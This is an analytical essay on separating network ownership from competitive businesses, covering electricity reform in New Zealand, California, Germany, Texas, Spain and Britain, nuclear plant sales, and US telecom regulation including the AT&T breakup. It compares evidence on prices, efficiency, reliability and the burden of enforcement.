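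The country had ended local supply monopolies in 1992 without creating an electricity regulator. It relied on general competition law, published accounts and a threat of price control that few companies took seriously. By 1998 few customers had switched supplier, household prices had risen, and the government feared that distributors were using profits from their lines to subsidise retailing. Most of its advisers saw bigger problems in having only two significant generating companies and no cheap way to bill customers who switched.

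The Electricity Industry Reform Act still required companies to separate their lines and energy businesses. It capped common ownership at 10 per cent and set a final deadline at the end of 2003. Companies that separated by July 1999 could buy other generation or retail businesses in the meantime, unless they were wholly community-owned. Every company chose the earlier date. Of 36 integrated businesses, 30 kept their lines and sold their customer bases.

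The buyers were mostly generators. The same Act had divided the main state-owned generator into three competing companies, which wanted customers of their own. The number of retailers fell from 36 to 11 within a year. Retailing, now separate from the lines, merged with generation, and "gentailers", companies that both generate and retail electricity, came to dominate the market.

The last big independent retailer, On Energy, had over 20 per cent of retail customers but only 5 per cent of generating capacity. New Zealand gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and in the dry winter of 2001 wholesale prices rose to as much as four times their usual level. When wholesale prices rise, a gentailer's power stations earn more, which offsets what its retail arm loses. On Energy had no such protection and could not buy enough from its rivals. It left the market that August and sold its customers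 to two state-owned companies.

Competition improved for a while. The share of customers served by someone other than their old local supplier rose from about 5 to 26 per cent, then levelled off after On Energy's exit. A new billing method, introduced in April 1999, may explain much of the improvement because it let customers switch without an expensive meter. The average price was 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour before the split and 13.1 cents after it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Households paid more and commercial customers less, but that shift had begun well before 1998.

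The lines companies did much better. Their operating cost per unit of electricity was on average 24 per cent lower after the split. Some of this came from mergers, which reduced the number of distributors from 43 in 1995 to 28 in 2007. After allowing for size, customer density, outages and technical progress, Nillesen and Pollitt attribute a 17 per cent reduction to the split itself. Customers received little of the saving, because without effective price control the companies' margins rose to about 62 per cent of revenue. The restructuring also cost roughly NZ$237 per customer, although part of that was a transfer from sellers to buyers.

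Filippini and Wetzel (2014), in *The impact of ownership unbundling on cost efficiency*, estimated the lowest cost at which each distributor could operate and measured how far its actual cost exceeded that minimum. In their working paper, which covers 28 companies from 1996 to 2011, they found a one-off improvement in efficiency of about 23 per cent when they treated the network as fixed and 15 per cent when they included the cost of capital.

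Service improved too. After the split, the average customer's time without power fell from 191 to 136 minutes a year, and interruptions fell from 2.7 to 1.8 a year. *Revisiting electricity liberalization and quality of service* (Nepal, de Carvalho and Foster, 2016) also found that the split reduced the length and number of outages, though it did not reduce the electricity lost in the wires.

All of these estimates lack a comparable group of distributors that stayed integrated, because nearly every distributor separated within about a year. In 1999 the government also proposed price controls on the lines companies, which responded with a twelve-month price freeze. That may also have led managers to cut costs and fix faults. The efficiency gain is probably real, because it is large and appears with two different methods, but it is hard to say how much of it required a change of owner.

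New Zealand has since loosened the separation of lines from generation and shifted its focus to the gentailers. Under the Electricity Authority's *Non-discrimination obligations* (2026), the four largest have had to treat outside buyers the same as their own retail arms since 1 July 2026. The rules cover risk management contracts, the protection against price spikes that On Energy lacked. Twice a year, each gentailer must show that its retail prices are consistent with the expected cost of its electricity. External auditors check compliance, and the regulator plans to review the wider package in 2027. Breaking up the gentailers was an issue before the 2026 election. According to interest.co.nz's *Willis*, Nicola Willis of the National Party argued that a break-up would signal to foreign investors that the country's energy was "up for grabs".

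### California and the missing contracts

California made nearly the opposite mistake. It opened its electricity market to competition in 1998 under a 1996 law, and its three large private utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations. They still had to supply millions of customers at frozen retail prices, but they bought much of their power on daily markets and had very few long-term contracts to fix the cost.

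In 2000, drought reduced hydropower from neighbouring states, natural gas became expensive and demand grew. Generators found they could raise prices further by holding back supply. Wholesale prices rose tenfold between December 1999 and December 2000, according to Hieronymus (2002). The utilities were paying far more for power than they could charge. In January 2001, amid rolling blackouts, the state began buying power for them. In April the largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy.

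A generator with retail customers has less to gain from withholding output to raise the market price. Suppose a company can produce 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour at a cost of $40 each, and that by producing only 900 it can raise the market price from $50 to $60. If it sells everything on the market, withholding raises its profit from $10,000 to $18,000. But suppose it has already promised 900 megawatt-hours to retail customers at $55 each. At full output it earns $14,500. If it holds back 100, it has nothing left to sell at the higher price and earns $13,500. A long-term contract with an independent retailer would remove the motive to withhold in the same way.

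Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2008), in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, tested this idea by simulating prices in California, New England and the mid-Atlantic market run by PJM. In the two eastern markets, many generators had retail customers or long-term supply commitments. Simulated prices there were close to actual prices when the simulations included these commitments and far higher when they did not.

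So the same combination of generation and retailing that drove out independent retailers in New Zealand restrained wholesale prices in the eastern United States. Neither case is strong evidence against separating the grid, but together they suggest that a government planning to divide a company should consider which contracts or mergers will replace its internal links.

MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, found that deregulation in the United States brought modest gains in efficiency but larger increases in markups. Consumers paid more, mainly because wholesale sellers had market power. To isolate the effect of deregulation, they matched utilities in restructured states with utilities of similar size and fuel mix in states that kept traditional regulation. Prices rose much more once the reforms were fully in effect than when they existed mainly on paper,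 according to the MIT Climate Portal's summary of the paper.

Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* reports the economist Jim Bushnell's observation that, without California, price increases in restructured states look similar to those elsewhere. This is a reason to check how much MacKay and Mercadal's result depends on one badly designed market, though it does not refute their study, which compares matched utilities. They also measured the combined effect of several reforms, including market pricing and the sale of power stations, so their finding is not an estimate of the effect of separating the grid.

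### Why the studies disagree

Governments rarely unbundled a grid without making other reforms at about the same time. They often privatised companies, created wholesale markets, broke up generators and introduced new price controls as well. Pollitt cites an analysis showing that European countries with more separation in transmission also tended to have more open retail markets, better access rules and more sophisticated ways of handling congestion. A regression on 16 or 18 countries with a decade or two of data cannot reliably separate the effect of unbundling from the effects of these other changes.

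Pollitt therefore called the statistical evidence weak and relied on case studies. He found these compelling because nearly all of the most successful reformers had separated ownership of their transmission grids. But case studies do not really solve the problem, because a government competent enough to carry out five reforms well may get good results even if one of them contributes nothing.

The places that reformed also differed beforehand from those that did not. The Cato Institute's *Electricity Restructuring* explains that some American states entered the 1990s with high electricity prices because their customers were paying for expensive nuclear plants and for contracts that federal law had pushed utilities into. High prices made reform more attractive. They would probably have eased anyway as the plants were paid off and the contracts expired, so a simple before-and-after comparison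 would count that decline as an effect of reform. Matching utilities by size and fuel reduces this problem, but it cannot fully account for why a state chose to reform.

Results also depend on the length of the study. South American countries introduced their reforms more gradually and in different orders, which makes the effects easier to tell apart. Schober found that ownership unbundling appeared to raise prices when he looked only at immediate effects, but when he allowed for delayed effects, later reductions roughly cancelled the early increase. Requiring equal access to the grid brought similar benefits without the cost of restructuring.

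### From legal to ownership unbundling

Most of these studies compare separation with integration. A government that already has legal unbundling needs to know what the last step, ownership unbundling, would add. In *Ownership unbundling in electricity markets*, Brunekreeft (2008) tried to answer this for German transmission with a cost-benefit analysis that covers 2010 to 2030 and takes legal unbundling as the starting point.

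The analysis depends mainly on whether the country has plenty of generating capacity. For the largest generator, Brunekreeft calculates a "residual supply index": the capacity left without that company's uncommitted power stations, divided by demand. Below 1, the country cannot meet demand without the company, which can then charge almost what it likes. He relates the index, R, to the markup of price over marginal cost with an equation estimated from German data:

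markup = 7.88 − 10.84R + 3.59R²

The markup is about 62 per cent at R = 1, 29 per cent at R = 1.1 and 3 per cent at R = 1.2. When supply is tight, a little extra capacity therefore greatly reduces the markup. These figures are rough, because the equation explains only about 16 per cent of the variation in the data.

Brunekreeft's base case is fairly favourable to ownership unbundling. It assumes that supply is tight, that separation brings forward new power stations and cross-border lines by a year, and that lost economies of vertical integration cost only €50 million a year. The net benefit over the whole period is €3.3 billion, or €3.68 per person per year, which is about 0.6 per cent of the German electricity sector's annual cost. In the scenario he considers most likely, with ample capacity and no faster construction, the benefit is about half as large.

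Even the €3.3 billion depends on a value judgement, because Brunekreeft counts a euro lost by producers as 80 cents. Consumers gain just under €20 billion through lower prices, and producers lose slightly more, partly because extra power stations cost money. If producers' losses are counted in full, the base case shows a small net loss, although the scenario with ample capacity remains positive.

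The result also depends on the assumption about vertical economies. Brunekreeft's low figure of €50 million is 0.1 per cent of the sector's annual costs, and his high figure of €250 million is 0.5 per cent. With the high figure, ample capacity and no faster construction, the result becomes negative. If ownership unbundling destroyed even a modest part of the 14 per cent saving that Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt estimated, the loss could easily exceed €250 million. Nobody has measured how much of that saving remains after legal unbundling, which is probably the most important gap in the evidence.

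The results for gas prices also suggest that going from legal unbundling to a full split adds little. New Zealand's lower costs are the best evidence for a full split, but its distributors previously had only to keep separate accounts and follow disclosure rules, so strict legal unbundling might have achieved much of the same improvement.

Pollitt notes that ownership unbundling costs less when a government is already restructuring the industry, or still owns the company, than when private shareholders have owned the company for years and its contracts have to be renegotiated.

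## Reliability when the grid is split among many firms

Studies of prices and costs don't show whether a divided industry can supply power reliably. An integrated utility could tell its own power stations what to do. After unbundling, the grid operator must use rules, contracts and prices to get the same response from dozens or even hundreds of companies.

### What a control room does

A grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Alternating current has a steady frequency, 50 cycles a second (hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America, and conventional generators spin in step with it. When a power station fails, the other machines cover the shortfall from their own spinning energy and slow down. At first, the frequency falls each second by

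f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost, S is the capacity of the generators still running, and H is the number of seconds for which their spinning energy could replace their full output. Suppose a 60-hertz grid has 50,000 megawatts of generators with an H of 5 seconds. If a 1,000-megawatt station fails, the frequency falls by 0.12 hertz per second. With no other response, it would reach 59.4 hertz, a dangerous level for the Texas grid, in five seconds. Automatic controls have to act before any person can, and the control room then finds power to rebuild the reserve.

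Voltage is a more local problem. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. A nearby generator or grid device has to supply or absorb the difference.

An independent system operator receives readings from power stations and major lines every few seconds. Its computers check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line or generator. The operator can order a station to start up or change its output, set the voltage generators should hold, and, as a last resort, make local network companies disconnect customers. It can also refuse a trade that would overload a line, or a request to take a line out of service when the grid is strained. But it usually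 cannot make a company build a power station, insulate a pipe or sign a better fuel contract, and it depends on the owners to report accurately what their equipment can do.

### Market monitors

Someone also has to notice when generators hold back output to raise prices, as they did in California. FERC's Order 719 (2008) requires each regional operator that FERC regulates to have a market monitor, which reviews the market's rules, reports on competition and refers suspected misconduct to FERC. The monitor may be a department of the operator or an outside firm. The operator pays for the monitor, usually through charges on market users, and must give it the data it needs, including confidential bids and costs.

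Monitors generally report to the grid operator's board instead of its managers, and a dispute at PJM shows why. In 2007 Joseph Bowring, who was PJM's monitor and its employee, told FERC that managers had interfered with his work. The settlement moved the job to a separate company, Monitoring Analytics. Texas separates the monitor further from the grid operator, ERCOT. The state's utility commission chooses the monitor, and ERCOT only pays for it.

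A monitor can have independence and data without having any power over the outcome. After the Texas blackouts of February 2021, the monitor, Potomac Economics, concluded that ERCOT had kept prices at the $9,000 emergency cap for more than a day too long. It first estimated the extra cost at $16 billion and recommended correcting the prices, but the commission refused. An AI testing body that could only publish its findings would be in much the same position.

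### How reliability rules became binding

American utilities founded NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-east. NERC wrote operating standards but could not fine companies that broke them. The system relied on utilities to spend money partly for their neighbours' benefit, which was easier to expect when utilities seldom competed.

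On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio spread across eight states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that it affected 50 million people, some of whom waited two days for power. In its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the Task Force identified four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy, the local utility, did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, including how little reactive power it had in reserve.
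- Its operators did not know what was happening, because their alarm software had failed.
- It had let trees grow too close to its lines. Three major lines touched trees within about 40 minutes.
- The regional reliability coordinators, above all the Midwest operator MISO, lacked the diagnostic tools to see the danger and warn others in time.

Little of this came from unbundling. FirstEnergy's power stations and lines still had the same parent company, and cutting back trees is a job for one company. But dividing responsibility between FirstEnergy and MISO did leave a gap, because MISO was supposed to monitor the region but could not do so properly.

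In a press release quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, the Task Force called for mandatory standards with penalties, and for funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw. Congress made standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC certified NERC as the body responsible for them in 2006, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007. The standards apply to owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, whether or not the companies are integrated, and they cover most of Texas, where FERC does not regulate wholesale prices.

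NERC and its regional bodies audit companies, investigate incidents and impose penalties. FERC can review those penalties and conduct its own investigations. The maximum penalty was originally $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. NERC's American funding now comes from charges that FERC approves and electricity users ultimately pay.

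The law left some gaps. The industry still votes on draft standards, and FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to address a problem but cannot write the standard. The law does not let either body order the construction of power stations, and it does not cover gas wells. The eastern grid has not had another failure on the scale of 2003, but such failures are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the penalties work.

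### Texas, February 2021

An Arctic front in February 2021 froze gas wells, wind turbines and power stations across Texas and neighbouring states. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages.

ERCOT's control room probably prevented a wider blackout. It began ordering network companies to disconnect customers at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, but power stations kept failing faster than demand fell. When the grid's frequency dropped below a threshold, operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays would have disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of generators, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The frequency recovered after more than four minutes. ERCOT still had to keep some customers disconnected for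 nearly three days, because an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity, almost half of the state's record winter demand, was unavailable for more than two of those days.

Across the whole affected region, freezing equipment caused 44 per cent of the failures at power stations, and fuel problems, mostly involving gas, caused 31 per cent. Many gas-fired stations had bought gas or pipeline space on "non-firm" contracts, which do not guarantee delivery, and pipeline companies build mainly for customers who pay for firm service. The blackouts also cut power to some of the facilities that supplied the stations with gas, which reduced the supply further. ERCOT had no authority over gas wells, and the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates gas production, did not require producers to prepare for winter.

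This was a failure of coordination between separate companies, but reuniting the electricity industry would not have fixed it, because traditional integrated utilities did not generally own the gas wells either. Integrated utilities were also not always better prepared. In the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool, where most utilities still owned both power stations and lines, 15 per cent of generating units had no winter plan, compared with 7 per cent in ERCOT. The figure was 4 per cent in MISO's southern region, where integrated utilities also predominate.

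ERCOT's neighbours lost less power partly because they could import more. MISO brought in nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east at the peak, while ERCOT's links to other grids could carry little more than 1,000. The cold also hit the regions differently, so comparing their outages does not isolate the effect of market structure.

The clearest failure was that winter protection had been recommended but not required. FERC and NERC had advised it after similar freezes in 2011 and 2018, yet 81 per cent of the freeze-related failures in 2021 occurred while temperatures were still above the unit's stated design limit. Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires power stations and critical gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather, and NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023.

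### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is a better test of separation because the dispute is between a grid company and the generators connected to its grid. Red Eléctrica owns and operates Spain's transmission grid, and its *Informe anual sobre las medidas adoptadas para la adecuada independencia* (2026) describes the company's model as ownership unbundling. Red Eléctrica therefore relies on technical rules and on services from other companies when it needs a power station to help control voltage.

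At about noon, power began to oscillate between parts of the European grid. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left each line carrying less power, which raised the voltage. From 12:32 it rose quickly. Some power stations disconnected to protect their equipment. They had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more stations to disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. Spain and Portugal then disconnected from the rest of the European grid and lost power.

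The Expert Panel (2026) that investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause. Its findings include shortcomings by nearly everyone involved:

- *Renewable generators* followed a Spanish rule that fixed the ratio of their reactive power to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a solar farm absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output. If solar farms cut output by 500 megawatts, the grid loses about 100 units (megavars) of absorption just when it may need more.
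- *Some conventional generators* did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. They were supposed to match a reference level at least 75 per cent of the time, but there was no financial penalty for falling short.
- *The owners of many generating plants* had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, so some plants disconnected too early.
- *Red Eléctrica* switched its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.
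- *Spanish regulations* allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines that Portugal limited to 420, which left little or no margin before generators disconnected.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one person from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, among the panel's 49 members, although experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel. The panel expressly avoided assigning blame or legal responsibility, and each side has used its findings. Redeia (2026), Red Eléctrica's parent, told shareholders that the panel had confirmed Red Eléctrica "did not fail". That claim goes further than the panel's report, and the manual switching counts against it.

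The large generating companies say that the operator had plenty of warning. Their association told the lower house of the Spanish parliament that disconnections of generators and customers rose 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023. This increase supports their claim, but it does not excuse generators that failed to provide the voltage control expected of them.

Responsibility for the rules was also unclear. Red Eléctrica proposed new voltage rules in July 2021, and the CNMC approved them in June 2025, two months after the blackout. The CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) explains that European law expects operators to buy services such as voltage control through a market unless a market would be inefficient, so the regulator ran pilot projects first. It also acknowledges that the law is unclear about who may update some of the rules. An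 integrated utility would still have needed good technical standards, but it could have changed the settings on its own plants without designing a market for voltage control. This is probably the most direct way separation contributed to the blackout.

Even so, separation did not require a four-year delay or prevent Spain from penalizing poor voltage control. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that renewable plants could control voltage, but Spain had not required them to. It also notes that Britain had already learned from a 2019 power cut to check more closely whether generators deliver the services they promise.

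The CNMC (2026) opened penalty cases in April, about a year after the blackout, but stressed that the cases did not by themselves attribute the blackout to the companies involved. Red Eléctrica (2026) denied any infringement and alleged a conflict of interest at the regulator. The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The first proposed fines are for minor infringements and cannot exceed €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The regulator can reduce Red Eléctrica's income more quickly through the operator's incentive payment for running the system, which it cut by 84 per cent for 2025, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

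Restoring power also exposed weak coordination between the grid operator and power stations. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that some power stations in the restart plan were unavailable when the operator needed them, and nobody had ever tested the whole process.

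Some large utilities want to take system operation away from Red Eléctrica, which owns the lines. They argue that it has a conflict of interest because it earns a return on its grid assets. Economistas Frente a la Crisis' *Cinco meses después del gran apagón* (2025) replies that the company is already independent of generation and retailing, and that the government approves its investment plans. The split would not have made any generator absorb more reactive power, and it would have put the shunt reactors in a different company from the control room that needs them.

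### Britain moves its operator into public hands

Britain has already separated running the grid from owning it. National Grid owns the high-voltage lines in England and Wales, and for years also ran the control room for all of Great Britain. In 2019 it moved the operator into a legally separate subsidiary. On 1 October 2024 the government bought the subsidiary for £630 million and turned it into a public corporation, the National Energy System Operator (NESO).

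The conflict of interest mainly concerned planning. The operator advised on which new lines the country needed, and its parent, National Grid, earned a regulated return on building them. A battery, or a contract that pays factories to use less power at busy times, might relieve a crowded line more cheaply, but would not earn National Grid that return. In 2021 Ofgem, the energy regulator, estimated that an independent operator could save consumers between £0.4 billion and £4.8 billion by 2050. Such a wide range suggests that the cost of the conflict was poorly understood.

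NESO's independence mattered within six months. In March 2025 a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London closed Heathrow for most of a day. The government and Ofgem asked NESO to investigate, and it found that National Grid's transmission company had detected high moisture in the equipment in 2018 and had not dealt with it. A National Grid subsidiary would have been investigating its own parent, though it might have reached the same conclusion.

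The grid has also kept running as it changes. UKERC reports that zero-carbon sources supplied a record 98.8 per cent of Britain's generation during one half-hour in April 2026. Work towards this began under the old owner, so the record shows that the handover did not disrupt operations, but not that public ownership improved them. Any gain from less biased planning will take years to appear, because large transmission lines take years to build.

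### Nuclear plants after their sale

Blackouts are rare and each has several causes, so the American nuclear industry offers better statistical evidence. Starting in the late 1990s, integrated utilities sold or transferred almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sell power on wholesale markets. The other reactors stayed with regulated utilities, so the two groups can be compared.

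The new owners had a stronger reason to keep reactors running. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales for each day it is shut. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers, including the cost of replacement power. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. Since a few large companies bought many of the plants, some of the gain may come from having one company run several reactors rather than from separation.

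More running time might also mean rushed maintenance. Hausman examined this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

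This makes sense if many faults that endanger safety also force a reactor to shut down. Owners then have a financial reason to prevent those faults, at least the fairly common ones. Hausman's data cannot show much about the risk of a catastrophic accident, which is too rare to measure and could cost the public far more than it costs the owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also remained the safety regulator after the sales, with its own inspectors at every plant and the power to order any reactor to shut down.

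### Separation or unclear responsibility?

The evidence suggests that reliability problems come more from unclear or unenforced responsibility than from separation itself. The 2003 blackout began inside a group that owned both power stations and lines. Nuclear reactors had safety records at least as good after they were separated from their integrated owners, and New Zealand's power cuts became shorter and less frequent after its local networks separated.

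Separation makes unclear responsibility more dangerous. If an integrated company discovers that its power stations respond badly to high voltage, a senior manager can order a change at all of them, although a poor manager may not. In a divided industry, someone has to write down what each company must do, check that it complies and penalise it if it does not. The rule also has to keep up with the technology, and Spain took four years to revise its rule while solar power was spreading quickly. A government therefore needs to settle who can change the technical rules, and how fast, before it divides an industry.

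## Telecoms: what each degree of separation took to police

Telephone regulators dealt with a technology that changed even faster than the Spanish grid, and they tried nearly every degree of separation, sometimes several on the same company. Their records show who monitored the network owner, how long it took to detect a breach, and how often the rules had to change.

### Separate subsidiaries and conduct rules

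In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service in the United States, began to consider what to do about computers. Businesses were starting to use distant computers over telephone lines, and the FCC feared that the telephone monopolies would use their control of the lines to take over the new market. It held three long proceedings, the Computer Inquiries, which led to decisions in 1971, 1980 and 1986. All three needed a legal boundary between regulated data transmission and unregulated data processing.

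In its first decision, the FCC tried to distinguish computers that ran the network from computers that people used at the end of the line (Cannon 2003, *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*). A telephone company with revenues of $1 million a year or more could process data only through a separate business with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment, and could not promote that business's services. According to Jamison and Sichter (2008), in *Business Separation in Telecommunications*, microprocessors soon made the FCC's definitions meaningless, because processing no longer happened in one identifiable place.

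The 1980 decision classified services instead. It called a service "basic" if it moved information without changing it, and "enhanced" if it used a computer to alter the information's content or format, or let the customer interact with stored information. The FCC now required only AT&T and GTE, another large telephone company, to set up a separate subsidiary, and it soon exempted GTE. The subsidiary had to buy its lines at the same published prices as everyone else.

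This boundary was clearer but had odd results. Connecting a call was basic, while recording a message when nobody answered was enhanced, because the message was stored information. A company under the rule could not simply add voicemail to the exchange that handled the call. Jamison and Sichter report that separation raised the cost of voice messaging and delayed new services, and within five years the FCC decided that separation's costs exceeded its benefits.

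In 1986 the FCC therefore replaced the subsidiary requirement with conduct rules. Before launching an enhanced service, a telephone company had to file a plan for giving rivals equal access. Cannon's *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* (2001) lists nine matters the plan had to cover, including technical interfaces, installation and repair. The company also had to divide its network into "building blocks" that rivals could buy separately. To catch discrimination, the FCC relied on complaints from rivals, independent audits of the accounts, and regular reports on the service that outsiders received.

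The new rules were also slow to administer. The FCC took over 200 days on average to approve a company's plan, and it had to defend the approach in court. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1990 because, by the FCC's account, the agency had not sufficiently justified giving up separate subsidiaries. The court reviewed the FCC's second attempt in 1994. By 2001 a company could choose between a separate subsidiary and the conduct rules, and it could post its plan online without waiting for approval. The FCC lifted these requirements from the telephone companies' broadband services in 2005, almost 40 years after it first took up the subject.

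The economist James Prieger could estimate the rules' effect because they were in force at some times and not at others. According to Jamison and Sichter, he found that the regional telephone companies would have introduced 62 per cent more enhanced services between 1987 and 1997 without the plan requirement. They use this as evidence against separation, but the requirement was part of the conduct rules that replaced separation, so it is better evidence against making companies wait for permission. The estimate also leaves out anything that independent companies created because they had fair access to the lines. Cannon counts about 7,100 internet service providers in North America by 2001, and thinks the Inquiries contributed to the internet's success.

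### Dividing AT&T

AT&T was the hardest company for the FCC to supervise. Schnitzer and Watzinger, who study the effect of its breakup on patents, put its share at over 85 per cent of both local and long-distance service and 82 per cent of telephone equipment. Its local companies bought equipment from its own factories, and its long-distance competitors could reach customers only through its local lines.

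From 1968 customers could attach other manufacturers' telephones to the network, but AT&T required a protective coupler, which it supplied itself. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, competitors complained that the couplers arrived slowly. The FCC struggled to judge whether the couplers were needed, and took about a decade to make them unnecessary by testing and registering telephones itself.

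The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, and much of its evidence concerned the FCC's failures. Judge Harold Greene, who tried the case, later summarised the testimony in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1987). Walter Hinchman, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau from 1974 to 1978, did not think the agency had controlled AT&T's competitive practices effectively. His predecessor, Bernard Strassburg, said that the Commission had a limited budget and depended largely on AT&T for technical information. Greene concluded that the FCC "is not and never has been capable of effective enforcement" against the company.

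The case took just over nine years from filing to breakup. Arguments about jurisdiction and evidence delayed it until 1978. The trial began in January 1981, and the two sides settled a year later, about three weeks before the trial would have ended. Greene approved the settlement in August 1982. He approved the reorganisation plan a year later (Congressional Research Service, 1984). The local companies became independent on 1 January 1984.

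The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement enforced by a court. It required the seven regional companies to give every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's. Previously, customers of MCI, an AT&T rival, had to dial an access code before each call. Once the regional companies had converted their exchanges, mostly by late 1986, customers could choose any carrier and dial normally. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to just over half in 1995, according to the FCC.

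Crandall, in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, calls the AT&T breakup the one clear success among American breakups under the main antitrust law, but thinks "a simple regulatory rule" could have achieved the same result. Canada's experience partly supports this view. Canada opened long distance to competition in 1992 without breaking up its telephone companies, and new carriers won customers there too. But the FCC had tried rules on AT&T for years. The regional companies had no long-distance business to protect, so they had much less reason than AT&T would have had to obstruct the conversion.

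### Twelve years of asking permission

The decree barred the regional companies from long distance, information services, equipment manufacturing and almost anything else that was not a regulated monopoly. Without these bans, each could have rebuilt a smaller version of the old AT&T. But Greene and the Justice Department then had to decide what the banned activities included and when a ban had outlived its purpose.

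The word "manufacturing" alone caused years of trouble. Greene ruled that it covered designing a product but not "conceptualization". *Judge Greene of the 21st Century*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes most economic regulation, quotes an official of the regional company US West who said its engineers could tell manufacturers yes or no but "can't talk in specifics".

A company could ask for a waiver, which had to pass through the Justice Department before it reached the judge. In 1984 Greene asked the department to finish each review within 30 days. Senator Larry Pressler gave the later record in the Congressional Record (1995), and the department supplied its own total for 1988:

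| Year | Requests the department dealt with | Average age of requests still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 23 | Just under 2 months |
| 1988 | 46 | Over 1 year |
| 1993 | 7 | 3 years |
| 1994 | 10 | 2½ years |

Even an uncontested request could be slow. One on international communications took seven months, although AT&T said after three months that it did not object. Another, combining 23 requests about mobile phones, paging and similar services, spent three years at the department. AT&T could take its own request about a mobile phone company directly to the court, and got a decision in seven months.

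Of the 266 applications that Pressler traced to the court, Greene approved 249 in full and 5 in part, denied 6, and had yet to decide 6. Pressler was arguing against a bigger role for the U.S. Department of Justice, which he said had about 50 people on telephone work, at a cost of $2 million or $3 million a year. The department's *Response of the United States in Opposition to Petition for a Writ* (1996) replied that the department had completed 40 reviews in 1995, many of them complex, and that the companies had filed more requests that year than in the previous three years combined.

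Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995), in *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment*, concluded that the delays cost far more than the reviews could have been worth, even if every decision was correct. For example, if 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, and each of those would benefit the public by $1 million a year but waits two and a half years, the delay costs $245 million. Refusing the other two would have to prevent more than $122 million of harm apiece to justify that cost. But this calculation leaves out deterrence. Companies that expect a review may not request the most harmful projects, so a high approval rate does not prove that the review was useless.

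Removing a ban altogether took much more work. For the first general review, in 1987, about 170 organisations and individuals intervened, and the court received some 300 briefs totalling 6,000 pages. The regional companies had to show that there was "no substantial possibility" that they could use their monopolies to impede competition in the new market. Greene found that the companies still controlled the local lines, and he kept the main bans. In March 1988 he let them carry other companies' information services but not create their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*.

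Three years later he lifted the ban on creating information services. The regional companies still had their local monopolies, but an appeals court had changed the test. As he explained in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1991), he now had to lift the ban unless the evidence showed that the companies' entry would be certain to lessen competition. The burden of proof may therefore matter as much as the location of the boundary.

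The companies meanwhile lobbied Congress over the dispute. Jamison and Sichter cite a *Washington Post* analysis which found that local and long-distance companies spent $166 million on lobbying from 1996 to 1998, more than the tobacco, aerospace and gambling industries combined.

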